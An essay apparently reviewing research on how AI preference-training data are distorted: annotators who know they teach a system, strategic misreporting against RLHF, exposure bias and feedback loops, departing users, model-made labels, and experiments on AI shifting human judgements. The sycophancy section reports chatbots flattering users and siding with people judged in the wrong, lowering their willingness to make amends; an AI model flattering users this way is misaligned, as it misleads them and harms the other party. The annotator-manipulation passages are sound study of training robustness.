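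Differences between the participants are harder to assess. The Prolific workers were 38 years old on average and the Frankfurt students about 25, and economics was the students' most common subject. Studying economics was the only personal characteristic that significantly predicted how often a dictator chose selfishly. Having many economics students could affect how generous the Frankfurt group was overall, but it does not readily explain why the students responded to personal risk and not to the presence of strangers.

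### Who notices the training

The American participants saw a reminder of the training in every round, whereas ordinary users are more likely to click through a consent form. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some ultimatum-game players agree to AI training and read how their data would train an AI for future participants.

Most participants agreed to the training, and most chose not to read about it. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Because the readers chose to read, they may have cared more about fairness from the start. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had much the same effect as a brief one.

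Inattention probably does not explain the German results, since the instructions described the algorithm in detail and participants filled in a questionnaire to check their understanding. For commercial products, though, the finding suggests that only a minority of the people whose choices are in a dataset will have been teaching the system, and that nothing in the record will identify them.

Some people may respond to training by withholding their data. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* that creators can limit access to existing work, change what they make next or stop making anything. Asking people for consent therefore affects both what they choose and who remains in the data.

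### Choosing in order to steer

People can also teach a system for their own benefit. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. Participants who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adjusted their behaviour on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked so that the platform would not recommend too much of the same.

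Suppose a listener would get 3 points of enjoyment from a song, but playing it will lead the system to suggest five similar songs that each annoy her by 1 point. She skips it to avoid a net loss of 2, and the system wrongly records that she dislikes the song.

A person using a personal recommender affects only her own recommendations, but annotators who train a shared system can influence the outcome for everyone. In the voucher example, 60 per cent of annotators ranked equal shares first, need second and first-come last. The other 40 per cent ranked need first, first-come second and equal shares last, and need won the Borda count.

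Now suppose the majority falsely claims to prefer first-come to need. If more than 20 annotators in every 100 do this, need drops below equal shares, and the majority gets its favourite. The minority can retaliate. It puts equal shares last, so it would rather have first-come, and it can help first-come by making the same false claim. If everyone does so, the totals are:

| | Honest answers | Majority misreports | Everyone misreports |
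|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.2 | **1.2** | 1.2 |
| Need | **1.4** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| First-come | 0.4 | 1.0 | **1.4** |

The assistant now recommends first-come, although every annotator prefers need. The developer sees unanimous support for first-come over need and has no reason to doubt it. Asking the same question twice would not reveal the misreporting, because an annotator who always misreports in the same direction gives the same answer both times.

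A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a rule picks one winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it always follows one particular person's preferences.

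The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not establish how often those situations arise. Exploiting one requires a fair idea of how others will answer, and a single ballot rarely changes the result of a vote among thousands. The danger is greater when annotators coordinate or when the training method gives one person's answers a very large effect.

Averaging annotators' preferences can give an annotator a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five annotators believe an assistant should give a stranger's payoff a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The average is 0.34. If the first annotator pretends to have a weight of −1.1, by consistently choosing options that hurt the stranger, the average falls to 0.1, the weight that annotator wanted. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 0.4 whether the first annotator reports 0.1 or −1.1.

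The median is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by lying, when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. The earlier voucher rankings fit such a line, so a developer could recommend the median annotator's favourite, equal shares. But in the hypothetical town of Ashton, residents would on average be much better off if vouchers were allocated by need. The median is hard to manipulate because it doesn't depend on how far away the other annotators' positions are, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect how much they stand to lose.

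### What strategyproof training gives up

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, including those designed to represent diverse preferences. A single strategic annotator can move the result arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. They also prove a trade-off between strategyproofness and performance. In the worst case, any strategyproof method must do k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of annotators.

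A simple strategyproof method shows how the loss can become so large. The developer draws one annotator at random and does whatever that person wants. Nobody has a reason to lie, because an annotator's answer matters only if they are drawn, and then a lie can only hurt them. Suppose each of ten annotators has a favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to all of them. The draw produces a total benefit of 1, but the compromise would have produced 9.

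Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a less drastic method, which estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median of the estimates, and chooses cautiously to allow for their uncertainty. They prove that the method is approximately strategyproof and that its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. The proof requires data that cover the relevant behaviour well enough. The developer also has to keep each annotator's answers separate from everyone else's.

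Whether protecting against dishonest answers is worth the drawbacks depends on who the annotators are and what they stand to gain. A crowdworker judging the tone of a poem has little reason to lie, but residents training the system that distributes their own town's vouchers have a strong one. Those residents also have the best claim to a say in how it works.

### Distortion or better evidence

Treiman and colleagues treat the change in behaviour as a problem for developers, because choices made during training may not match a person's ordinary preferences. They are right if the aim is to predict ordinary behaviour. For example, an AI proposer that learned from people who were teaching it would predict too many refusals and offer more than it needed to.

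A system that has to decide between people needs evidence of what people think anyone ought to do, as well as predictions of what they will do. A responder who turns down a $2 offer in order to teach a machine gives up money to provide that evidence. This choice may be a better guide to how a machine should treat strangers than what the same person would accept if no one were learning from it.

These results call for caution because the researchers did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a refusal would teach it. Refusals teach a proposer that tries to maximise its earnings to offer more, but they teach a machine that copies the responder to refuse, which leaves both sides with nothing. A participant who refuses an offer out of a wish for fairness can therefore train a machine that wastes money.

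People who know they are teaching a machine also want to teach it different things, and their lessons are not necessarily good. The Twitter users who trained Tay to be obscene knew they were teaching it, and even well-meaning teachers can disagree about what is fair.

The German results make it difficult to say what the undistorted choice would be. Students drawn from the same pool chose selfishly about 59 per cent of the time when they risked getting the receiver's share, 70 per cent when they were the only teacher and 79 per cent when they were one of a hundred. A developer who wants their real preferences would have to decide which condition is the right one. For rules about dividing money between strangers, the refund example gives a reason to prefer the first, in which the chooser may receive either share.

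The listener who skips a song she enjoys is honestly signaling that she doesn't want more like it. The system wrongly treats the skip as a sign that she disliked the song, and a developer can fix this by asking both whether she liked it and whether she wants more like it. The annotators who claim that first-come, first-served is better than priority by need are deliberately answering the developer's question falsely. Clearer questions will not help, so the developer needs a rule that makes lying less rewarding, or annotators who gain less from it.

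If teachers are honest, the developer can at least record the conditions under which they chose. Treiman and colleagues recommend documenting and accounting for the differences between informed and uninformed users. Klockmann and colleagues go further and want the people who supply training data to have explicit, visible responsibility for the result. That is hard to arrange honestly in a large dataset, where each person's influence is tiny. In their experiment, sharing the task with even one other person made people more selfish.

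## How the system decides which choices it gets to see

Annotators can only choose between the options on the screen, even if they answer honestly and their preferences never change. Exposure refers to which options and which people a system includes in its data. Through exposure, a system can end up with an inaccurate model of what people want without changing anyone's preferences.

Suppose an app helps households divide their bills by suggesting one of two rules. It suggests rule A to 900 households, of which 450 adopt it, and rule B to 100 households, of which 80 adopt it. B's adoption rate is 80 per cent and A's is 50 per cent, but a developer who trains on the adoptions alone will conclude that people prefer A, largely because the app suggested it nine times as often.

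### Correcting for what people saw

The usual correction is inverse-probability weighting. Each choice counts as one divided by the probability that the system would offer that option to that person. If the app assigned the rules at random, the probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B:

A: 450 / 0.9 = 500

B: 80 / 0.1 = 800

These figures estimate how many of the 1,000 households would adopt each rule if the app offered it to all of them. A household that would adopt B has a one in ten chance of seeing it and counts as ten households if it does, so on average it counts as one.

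Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues tested the weighting correction on film ratings in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). They knew every rating but revealed only about 5 per cent, mostly high ones. They compared two sets of predictions that were perfect except for the same number of false five-star ratings. The true ratings in those cases were four stars in the first set and one star in the second, and the true average errors were 0.026 and 0.102 stars. Without weighting, the errors estimated from the revealed ratings were 0.173 and 0.011, which made the worse predictions look better. With weighting, the estimates matched the true errors.

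The correction works only if the developer knows how likely the app was to suggest each option. If the developer wrongly believes that the app suggested B to 20 per cent of households, the estimates become 563 for A and 400 for B, and A again appears more popular. Targeting causes a similar error. Suppose half of the 1,000 households would always adopt B and the other half would adopt it one time in five. If the app targets likely adopters by suggesting B to 75 households of the first kind and 25 of the second, 80 will still adopt it. The developer will still estimate that 800 of the 1,000 households would adopt B, but the true figure is 600. To correct this, the developer needs to use separate probabilities for the two kinds of household, 0.15 and 0.05.

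A developer who controls what people see can record these probabilities. When users choose what to look at, as on a film streaming service, the developer has to estimate the probabilities. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called checking such estimates for exposure bias an open problem.

Estimates are also erratic for options the app rarely shows. If the app suggests B to one household in a hundred, each adoption counts as 100, so one household can move the estimate from 800 to 900. If the app never suggests B, there are no choices to weight, so the data cannot show whether anyone would have wanted it.

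### Replies that nobody was offered

Preference data for chatbots often have this last problem, because the replies that annotators compare usually come from language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only produces secular replies, annotators who would prefer a religious one can't show it. In the voucher example, dropping an option changed the ranking of the others, but here the missing option is the one some people would have chosen.

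The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose between a standard reply from one model and three replies the researchers had prepared. Many of the prepared replies contrasted traditional with secular values, or economic and physical security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country.

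Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. On average, a set of four replies from one model included a traditional reply 15 per cent of the time and a security-minded one 30 per cent of the time. These figures are approximate because another language model classified the replies, and it matched the researchers' own labels on 80 to 91 per cent of the replies they had labelled. Standard training methods did poorly at learning the missing preferences from such data and from the PRISM dataset, whose replies came from 21 different models.

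Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably widen the range of values in their replies. Asking a model for four replies representing diverse values worked much better. It raised the proportion of sets with a traditional reply to 60 per cent and the proportion with a security-minded reply to 53 per cent, so the models could write these replies but did not do so by default.

A developer can use the same approach for advice about other people. If every candidate reply to a complaint about a noisy neighbour takes the user's side, annotators can't teach the chatbot to consider the neighbour. But someone still has to notice that the replies should differ in whether they consider the neighbour.

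### How a small difference can take over

The app's suggestions in the bills example were fixed, but many systems use past choices to decide what to offer next, as in the earlier example of police patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that this kind of feedback loop can keep amplifying itself even when every record is accurate.

The model has two districts and one officer. It represents the crime records as an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. The officer finds crimes at the district's true rate, so the only flaw in the data is that crimes in the other district go unrecorded that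 day.

If the two crime rates are equal, the mix of balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at half and half. The starting counts determine how likely each final mix is. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final mix is equally likely, so the police may permanently favour one of two identical districts.

If the crime rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the patrols end up entirely in B, although dividing them in proportion to crime would give B about 52 per cent. When the patrols are evenly split, B produces about 52 per cent of new records. Those records send more patrols to B, which raises its share of the next records. B's share of patrols keeps growing because its share of new records is always larger.

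The proof describes what happens eventually, which can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 records, the model's average behaviour implies that B will receive two-thirds of the patrols only after about 300,000 recorded crimes. The loop moves faster when the rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first district, although a split proportional to the incident rates would have sent it only 57 per cent. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

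The remedy is a version of inverse-probability weighting. If the police visit one of two districts 90 per cent of the time, they discard 90 per cent of the crimes they find there and 10 per cent of those they find in the other. If crime rates are equal, records from both districts then accumulate at the same rate. In the simulations, this brought the patrols back to roughly the right proportions. The remedy may fail if officers find crime more easily in some districts than in others, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime records are skewed in this way.

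The urn model also describes an app that suggests bill-sharing rules in proportion to past adoptions. Rule B has the higher adoption rate, so it would eventually displace rule A, even though half of the households would adopt A if they saw it. An app that always suggested the rule with the most adoptions so far would instead stay with A and never collect the data showing that more households would accept B.

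MusicLab, an experiment with real listeners, produced a similar pattern. Lerman recounts that participants saw songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that gained an early lead became more visible and got more downloads. Different songs became popular in otherwise identical settings, and a song's quality, measured in a separate group, poorly predicted its success. Participants may also have taken popularity as a recommendation, so visibility may not explain the whole effect.

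In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. They compared several common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on what each user would actually enjoy. To measure sameness, they calculated how much the items chosen by similar users overlapped. They counted only overlap beyond what the ideal recommendations produced, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things.

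When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then recovered. When they were retrained at every step on the accumulated choices, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than was good for them, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who enjoyed their items least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. These simulations do not measure the effect on any real platform, but they show that growing similarity in behaviour is not evidence that tastes are converging.

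### When badly served people leave

People can also disappear from the data by giving up on the system. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe how this can turn a small disadvantage into a large one:

1. The developer trains the system to make the average error as small as possible.
2. A minority contributes little to the average, so the system makes larger errors for its members.
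3. More of them leave.
4. The next round of data contains fewer of them, and the errors for those who remain grow.

For example, suppose an online forum's moderation software has one setting, from 0 (delete no rude posts) to 1 (delete them all). There are 600 lenient members who want 0 and 400 strict members who want 1. The software minimises the average squared distance between the setting and what members want, so it chooses 0.4, the members' average. Each month, the proportion of each group that leaves equals that group's squared distance from the setting, and 100 new members of each kind join. The numbers then change as follows:

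| Month | Lenient members | Strict members | Setting | Share of strict members who then leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 1 | 604 | 356 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 2 | 621 | 315 | 0.34 | 44% |
| 3 | 651 | 276 | 0.30 | 49% |
| 4 | 693 | 240 | 0.26 | 55% |
| 5 | 747 | 208 | 0.22 | 61% |

After five months no member has changed their mind and equal numbers of each kind have joined, yet the data seem to show opinion moving towards leniency. Starting with equal groups would not prevent this. The forum is in balance with 400 members on each side, but any small difference in numbers grows by about a quarter each month. Hashimoto and colleagues found the same instability in a simulation of two equal groups that the system initially served equally well. Chance differences gave one group a slight lead, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the other remained in the data.

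They propose distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case instead of the average. It gives extra weight to the people for whom the model's error is largest and ignores those for whom it is below a threshold. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but must specify the smallest group the method should protect. In the forum, minimising the error of the worst-off group would keep the setting at 0.5, whichever side was larger.

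The method minimises a number that is at least as large as the average error of every group above the stated size, so the system is guaranteed to serve all of those groups well only when that number is low. If errors stay low enough in every round and enough newcomers keep arriving from each group, no group shrinks below the stated size and the guarantee still holds. Hashimoto and colleagues say this condition is hard to verify in practice.

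They also tested the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. A thousand Mechanical Turk workers retyped tweets in either African-American English or standard American English, then said whether they would keep using the software. For the African-American English tweets, the worst-case method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers who would keep using the software from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction fell only slightly for the standard American English tweets. But the researchers assigned the dialects to the workers and used their survey answers to simulate users leaving, so they did not observe minority users actually leaving a service.

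Giving extra weight to large errors also increases the influence of any annotator whose answers fit the model badly, including one who answers dishonestly. In the earlier example, by contrast, the median limited the influence of an annotator who exaggerated. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's data can look like a minority's. They also consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime and university admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

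*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly assumes that people use an assistant less as it represents their values less accurately. In both models, the people affected can stop using the system. But the neighbour in the quarrel cannot stop a chatbot from advising the other side, so even if dissatisfied users left in large numbers, a developer would not learn how the neighbours felt.

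### Labels that come from a model

The choices themselves may come from a model. A developer may use a language model to judge replies instead of paying annotators, or an annotator may ask a chatbot which reply is better and submit its answer.

Suppose people are split 60 to 40 between two replies, and a chatbot always picks the more popular one. If half of the annotators copy the chatbot, the recorded split becomes 80 to 20. If the chatbot always picks the less popular reply instead, the recorded split becomes 30 to 70, and that reply appears to be the more popular one. Recruiting more annotators does not correct the split if they copy at the same rate.

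For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent human judgements on each example, 31,250 in all. They found that AI judges and reward models matched human ratings less well when annotators disagreed about replies of similar overall quality. Model-made labels are therefore less reliable on contested examples, where a developer most needs to know how opinion is divided.

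Jiang and colleagues also claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, so combining several models may add less variety than developers expect. The evidence for this claim is weaker. They treated similarity scores above 0.8 as near-repetition, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of replies to the same prompt scored above 0.8 even when the replies expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but neither team measured how similar people's own answers would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, although there were many rarer comparisons. Their criticisms do not concern the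 finding about AI judges.

It is hard to tell how often annotators rely on chatbots, because a choice copied from a chatbot looks the same as an independent one. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) concludes that there is not enough evidence to say how widely people in general let AI replace their own judgement. It cites experiments in which AI improved individuals' writing or ideas but made different people's work more alike. These experiments concerned creative work, not preference labels, and nobody has studied what happens when the more uniform work becomes training data for the next model. The paper adds that removing machine-written text from a dataset would not restore people's independence if a chatbot had already shaped what they did.

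### Who bears the cost of experiments

A common reply to the exposure problem is to offer some options at random, and this works in the models. Random patrols would reveal the true crime rates in the urn model, and random recommendations did not make users too alike in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues. Randomising also gives the developer the known, non-zero probabilities that weighting requires.

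Random recommendations do little worse than give a listener a few dull songs, but experimenting with scarce goods can cause serious harm. Suppose a town tries a new voucher policy on 100 households, and it keeps 30 of them warm through the winter when the usual policy would have kept 60 warm. What the town learns may help other households in later years, but 30 more households went cold that winter than would have under the usual policy.

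The burden can also fall more heavily on small groups. A test's precision depends mainly on how many people take part, so learning equally well about a small group and a large one requires similar numbers from each. A trial with 100 households involves 1 per cent of a group of 10,000 but half of a group of 200. If the town instead tests 1 per cent of everyone, it will include only two households from the smaller group and learn almost nothing about that group.

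Schnabel and colleagues compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a treatment. Patients in a medical trial normally agree to take part. But when a chatbot tries out a different kind of advice on a user who is quarrelling with a neighbour, the neighbour may never learn about it, and the user's consent would not cover the neighbour.

Developers can avoid much of this harm by asking people about hypothetical choices instead of testing real decisions on them. Zhang and colleagues could offer people unusual replies without making anyone live with the consequences, and the kidney researchers asked about every pair of patient profiles without allocating any organs. But these answers only show what people think of outcomes they have imagined. A household may approve of giving vouchers to whoever applies first, then change its mind after having to queue all morning.

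## Evidence that AI systems change what people choose

The household that changes its mind after queuing is an example of preference drift, which is any change in people's preferences over time. An AI system can cause this drift. For example, a chatbot that keeps blaming the neighbour may make a user less willing to make peace, and the user's next ratings will reflect that.

Experiments on whether AI systems change people's choices measure different things. Participants who pick what the system is recommending may only be following advice. They have learned something if they judge a new case differently before seeing any advice. A survey can show that their stated opinion has changed, but only a later test without the system can show whether the change lasts. Researchers also need a comparison group, because people influence each other too, and because answers shift during an experiment even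 without outside influence.

### A slight bias, enlarged and passed on

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. The main experiment tracked a bias as it passed from people to an algorithm and then to other people.

Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The bias was strongest in the first quarter of the trials, when they answered "more sad" nearly 57 per cent of the time, and then shrank.

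Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad. The network could do the task well, because it was right 96 per cent of the time when they trained it on correct answers. It enlarged the bias because the human answers were noisy, with only 63 per cent correct. When they trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", the network gave that answer every time. If the faces don't help to predict the answer, the best strategy is always to give the more common one, which is right 53 per cent of the time. When the answers were accurate apart from the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

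Preference data on contested questions are also noisy, as the repeated kidney surveys showed, so a system that always picks the higher-scoring option can enlarge a small bias in the same way.

Fifty new participants then judged 150 sets alone, without any overall bias, and another 300 with the network. For each of those 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could switch. They switched in 33 per cent of disagreements. Even before they saw the network's answer, they became more likely to answer "more sad". The proportion of these first answers rose from 49.9 per cent to an average of 56.3 per cent, an effect of 0.84 standard deviations, and reached 61 per cent in the last of six blocks.

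For comparison, the researchers had 50 people study the original participants' answers and then judge new sets. They answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, not reliably different from the original participants' 53 per cent. Another 50 people saw this group's answers instead of the network's, and their first answers did not reliably change.

This comparison changed two things at once, because the network was more biased than the human partners and participants also knew it was an AI. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups of 50 in which they misled participants about the source:

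| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Whether participants immediately switched their answers depended mostly on whether they believed their partner was an AI. The bias they learned depended on both the partner's actual answers and whether the partner was labelled as an AI or a human, so part of the difference between AI and human partners came from people's trust in AI.

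The experiment ran the loop only once and did not train a second network on the last group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the learned bias lasts. People have little attachment to their opinion of a dozen faces seen for half a second, so their views on who should get a kidney may be harder to change.

### Choosing with the advice in view

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested 782 people in four experiments on gender stereotypes (*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*). Participants looked at faces of young white adults and picked the character traits that fitted their first impression. Earlier raters had scored how strongly people associate each trait with men or women.

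In the first two experiments, participants judged 24 faces without recommendations, choosing two of six traits for each. They then judged 24 new faces with two traits highlighted, which the researchers had chosen beforehand but presented as an AI's recommendations. Without recommendations, participants tended to choose male-associated traits for men and female-associated traits for women. Stereotypical recommendations strengthened this tendency. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it, and participants chose more male-associated traits for women than for men. In the second experiment, with 191 people, the choices of the two groups differed by 2.59 standard deviations.

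This effect is about three times as large as the one on the face judgements, but the two were measured differently. The highlighted traits stayed on the screen while participants chose, and clicking on them was an easy way to finish a task with no right answer. The researchers did not add a later round without recommendations. Their results show that advice can change the choices a developer records, but they don't show that anyone's view of men and women changed. They also don't show that advice from an AI has more influence than advice from a person, because nobody received the same recommendations from a person.

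Allan and colleagues report that stereotypical recommendations had more influence than contrary ones. In the second experiment, the bias in participants' choices was 46 per cent as large as the bias in the recommendations when these were stereotypical, and 29 per cent as large when they were contrary. However, this measure does not subtract the bias that participants started with. Stereotypical recommendations add to that bias, whereas contrary ones must first cancel it, so the percentages would differ even if both kinds moved people equally far. Participants were also less willing to accept female-associated traits for men than male-associated traits for women, which is better evidence of resistance.

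In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote short character descriptions from traits the researchers supplied. These descriptions also strengthened or reversed the stereotypes, and contrary advice was more persuasive with an explanation than without one. Allan and colleagues conclude that well-designed systems could remove existing bias. But the participants who reversed their stereotypes were still biased, now in the opposite direction.

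### Learning someone else's idea of fairness

A study of the ultimatum game more directly concerns the social preferences that a system might learn. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, tested whether people can learn to dislike inequality that favours them. Participants played as responders and received offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar.

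Few people refuse 90 cents on the grounds that the proposer will get only 10. In the earlier utility formula, accepting is worth 90 − 80w and refusing is worth zero, so a responder should refuse only if w is above 1.125. That is more than twice the average weight of even the strong altruists among the Swiss students. A responder who refuses gives up 90 cents to object to the inequality itself, and cannot be doing so out of generosity, because the proposer loses 10 cents too.

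The first experiment had 200 participants and three stages:

1. Participants accepted or refused offers for themselves.
2. They decided on behalf of another responder, called the Teacher, and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred.
3. They decided for themselves again.

One group of participants, half of the total, had a Teacher who usually refused only offers that gave the Teacher less than half. The second group had a Teacher who usually refused unequal offers, including those that gave the Teacher more than half. Between the first and last stages, refusals of a 90-cent offer rose by about 15 percentage points more in the second group than in the first, and refusals of a 70-cent offer rose by about 10 points more. The second group's fairness ratings of the two offers also fell by about one point more on a seven-point scale.

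The comparison is good because both groups practised deciding for a Teacher, and only the Teacher's attitude to favourable offers differed. A second experiment also found that people could acquire this aversion. Participants' choices during the learning stage best fitted a model in which they inferred how much the Teacher disliked inequality, instead of memorising a response to each offer. The final stage came after the training, but the experiment did not test whether the change would last. Some participants may also have been repeating the answer they had just learned was approved.

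The researchers presented the Teacher as another person, so any conclusion about AI is an inference. The face experiment gives that inference some support, because participants learned more from a partner they believed was an AI. But they may have deferred to the AI because they thought it was better at reading faces, and people have less reason to think an AI is a better judge of fairness.

If the inference holds, it would apply to annotators as well as users. Annotators who are hired to answer as the developer would, and who receive corrections, are in much the same position as these participants. They might carry some of the developer's views into a later job where they are supposed to represent the public.

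### Flattery and the other side of a quarrel

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied its effects on people in conflicts. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided that all 2,000 posters were, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

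The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a flattering or a critical model. The table shows how far ratings from people who received flattery differed from those of people who received criticism, on seven-point scales:

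| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

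The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people had already formed a view of it. Participants were then about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or change their behaviour with the flattering model than with the critical one, compared with 28 and 21 per cent less willing for the imagined conflicts. The researchers had asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. More serious disputes might produce larger effects, or smaller ones if people hold firmer views about them.

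These ratings are all intentions and opinions that participants reported once, and Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone later apologised. The closest measure of behaviour comes from letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery.

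The experiments also lacked a neutral group, so the gap between the groups could mean that flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship, that criticism made them more willing, or both. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. The gap still matters in practice because the flattering model in the live chat approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Replacing such a model with a more critical one should therefore make people more willing to repair relationships, at least in the short term.

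Participants trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they believed an AI had written it than when they believed a person had, but it affected their judgement of the conflict just as much. In the face experiment, by contrast, the label changed how much people learned. Flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may help explain their effect on participants' judgement, although the researchers did not test this directly.

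Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make amends, so training on such ratings would make flattering replies more common. The person who never receives an apology does not rate the reply, and the flattered user is poorly placed to report the harm because they have become more convinced of being right. Cheng and colleagues infer that this process has probably already made chatbots more flattering, but they only measured the ratings and did not train a model on them.

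Evidence about longer use of chatbots is weaker. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. Participants who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the other way round.

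### Switching a feed on and off

The longest controlled test of opinion change is a seven-week experiment on X, run in the summer of 2023 and reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). X users could then choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it. The main sample was 4,965 people, about three-quarters of whom had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

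Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made their political opinions more conservative. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, their answers were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those of people who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change detectably.

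Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Their opinions also moved in a conservative direction, but only by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The reported significance level implies a 95 per cent range from about −0.03 to 0.06, so the experiment would probably have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's initial effects persist, but they did not switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people. They infer persistence from people who already used the algorithmic feed, whose opinions it may never have changed. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, so they might also react differently to the same posts. The difference between switching on and off remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics,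 but unrecorded traits could still explain it.

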